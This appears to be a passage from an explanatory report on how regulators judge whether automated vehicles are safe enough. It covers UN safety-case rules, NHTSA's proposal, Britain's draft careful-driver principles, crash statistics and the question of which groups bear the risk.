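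IIHS could correct the omission within a year because it didn't need a legislature or an international vote. Official rules take longer to change. In November 2026, experts working on the UN's crash rules listed rotational forces on the head, soft tissue injuries to the neck, and abdominal injuries among the gaps in the current regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Their final report is due in December 2027, and only then could anyone start to amend the regulations.

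Ratings can influence the law as well as demand more than it does. The same website reports that CLEPA, which represents makers of car parts, wants planned UN requirements for systems that warn inattentive drivers to be no stricter than Euro NCAP's. A single set of requirements would spare suppliers from designing for two tests. But if regulators always agreed to such requests, the law could never be stricter than a voluntary rating.

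### From fixed tests to a safety case

The UN's new rules for automated driving rely mainly on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring of the cars in service, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. They do so because nobody can list every situation a car will meet in traffic the way a regulator can list the forces a seat belt has to withstand.

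A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company claims that its taxi will stop for any pedestrian who crosses in front of it on city streets at night. It argues that the sensors detect people at 60 metres and the taxi needs only 25 metres to stop, and it supports this with evidence from simulations, a test track and supervised driving. If an assessor asks about heavy rain, and the sensors turn out to detect people at only 20 metres, the argument fails for those conditions. The company then has to improve the sensors, or make the taxi slow down or keep it parked in heavy rain.

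The management system is the maker's set of procedures for finding and controlling such problems, from design until the last car is out of use. Under the UN rules, the maker must also report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules are written for cars that do not change their driving behaviour by learning on the road. A car that did might soon behave quite differently from the one the authority assessed.

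The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026 in two versions. Countries that use self-certification, such as the United States and Canada, got Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which binds a country only once that country writes it into domestic law. Countries that use type approval got UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that this regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add the UN regulation to those rules.

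Both versions require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but they treat this as a general concept and don't set a number. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept. The manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a human driver, or show that the car behaves as a careful person would. The draft doesn't rank these approaches. As with the tests that EN 18286 requires, the company would propose its own pass mark, although in Europe an authority would have to accept the argument before the car went on sale.

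The American system has no such step. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, supported much of the UN draft but warned NHTSA that without independent review a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its car was safe enough, it warned. It asked for objective criteria, outside verification and reports that include the distance driven. Crash counts, like the FDA's counts of incident reports, mean little without a measure of use.

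NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). To make the rules binding, it would have to fit a judgement based on argument into a system built on objective tests. It could require companies to submit a safety case, since anyone can verify that they have done so, but this is the kind of paperwork requirement that Consumer Reports fears.

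### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has described the human benchmark in more detail. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must use when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Act sets two aims for automated vehicles: they should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without.

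The Department for Transport's June draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent" to such a driver, although the Act allows a higher one. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. The government had apparently not published a final statement by the start of December, and the full legal framework is due by late 2027, Beyond the Vote (2026) reports.

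Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. The vehicle should obey traffic laws, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, act predictably, and stay within the limits of its design. Driving examiners already judge people on this kind of behaviour, and Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt their assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping: a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

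The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it mainly for lack of data. Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers have one fatal crash per 200 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash before there was less than a 5% chance that a fleet no safer than those drivers would match its record. It would take 500 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, 24 years to cover that distance. Minor crashes are common enough to measure within months, but a system that has fewer of them doesn't necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

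American experience suggests that automated cars can be safe. The department cites research by Waymo, a robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims. But these figures cover one company's cars on American roads, and they mostly compare them with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The draft principles call for comparisons with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

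Judging behaviour lets ministers decide before a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles. But it assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will have a careful driver's crash record. This is reasonable for people, because someone who drives well in traffic for an hour can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian lying in the road. A machine might drive perfectly for an hour and still miss the pedestrian. The department expects automated vehicles to bring some different risks, and the Act requires it to report every year on how they perform.

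Critics of the draft standard also argue that it sets too low a bar for a machine. Suppose a child runs out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. An attentive driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 23 metres to stop, and would hit the child at roughly 25 kilometres an hour. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds could stop in less than 16 metres. If the benchmark is a human driver, an automated car that could have stopped but didn't might still pass. The principle on hazards offers some protection because it calls for timely action to avoid or minimise harm, but it doesn't specify whether "timely" is judged by a human's abilities or the car's.

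The European Transport Safety Council, a group that campaigns for safer roads, made a similar argument about draft rules for automated driving. It wanted the rules to require better safety than recent accident data show, because matching the current record would not improve it. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of US adults said automated vehicles should meet stricter standards than ordinary cars.

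The British government argues that careful drivers are already safer than average ones, and that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. Companies also said that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. The argument about delay is serious as long as the vehicles replace average drivers. If they mainly replace professional drivers with excellent records, introducing them sooner would do little to improve road safety.

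### Good enough for whom

An average can improve while some people become less safe, as in this invented city.

| Deaths per year | Before automated cars | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Automated cars could reduce total road deaths by twenty a year while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who may never have used one, rise by ten. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that the total alone should not decide whether such vehicles are safe enough, and that legal and ethical questions also matter.

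In the British draft, the department partly agrees, writing that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the principle is weaker, since under it vehicles should avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A lawyer could argue that causing ten deaths to prevent thirty is proportionate. Removing "disproportionate" would protect pedestrians better, but could also keep a car off the road over a tiny increase in risk to one small group.

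The total number of crashes can also rise even when vehicles become safer per mile. If automated taxis have 40% fewer crashes per mile than the drivers they replace, but are so cheap that people travel twice as far, total crashes rise by 20%. The Act's second aim, that roads be safer than they would otherwise have been, should cover this, but an official assessing one vehicle can't predict how much traffic it will generate.

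In May 2026, a representative of Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and other sentient beings, proposed to the UN experts that the definition of "other road user" include animals. The draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, because cars have to respond to animals such as deer. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects too, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further.

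None of this establishes whether an automated car is useful to the person inside it. The British draft leaves passengers' wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, notes that owners of cars that sometimes hand control back to a person have to know how to operate them safely, even if the cars drive well. A badly refitted sensor could also make a safe car unsafe. In November 2026 the Institute of the Motor Industry called for compulsory standards of competence for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

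Local authorities may ask the broader questions instead. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes accessibility, congestion and passengers' safety among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, and discusses taxi drivers' jobs. A wheelchair user may care most about whether the vehicle has a ramp, which a national test of safe driving wouldn't check.
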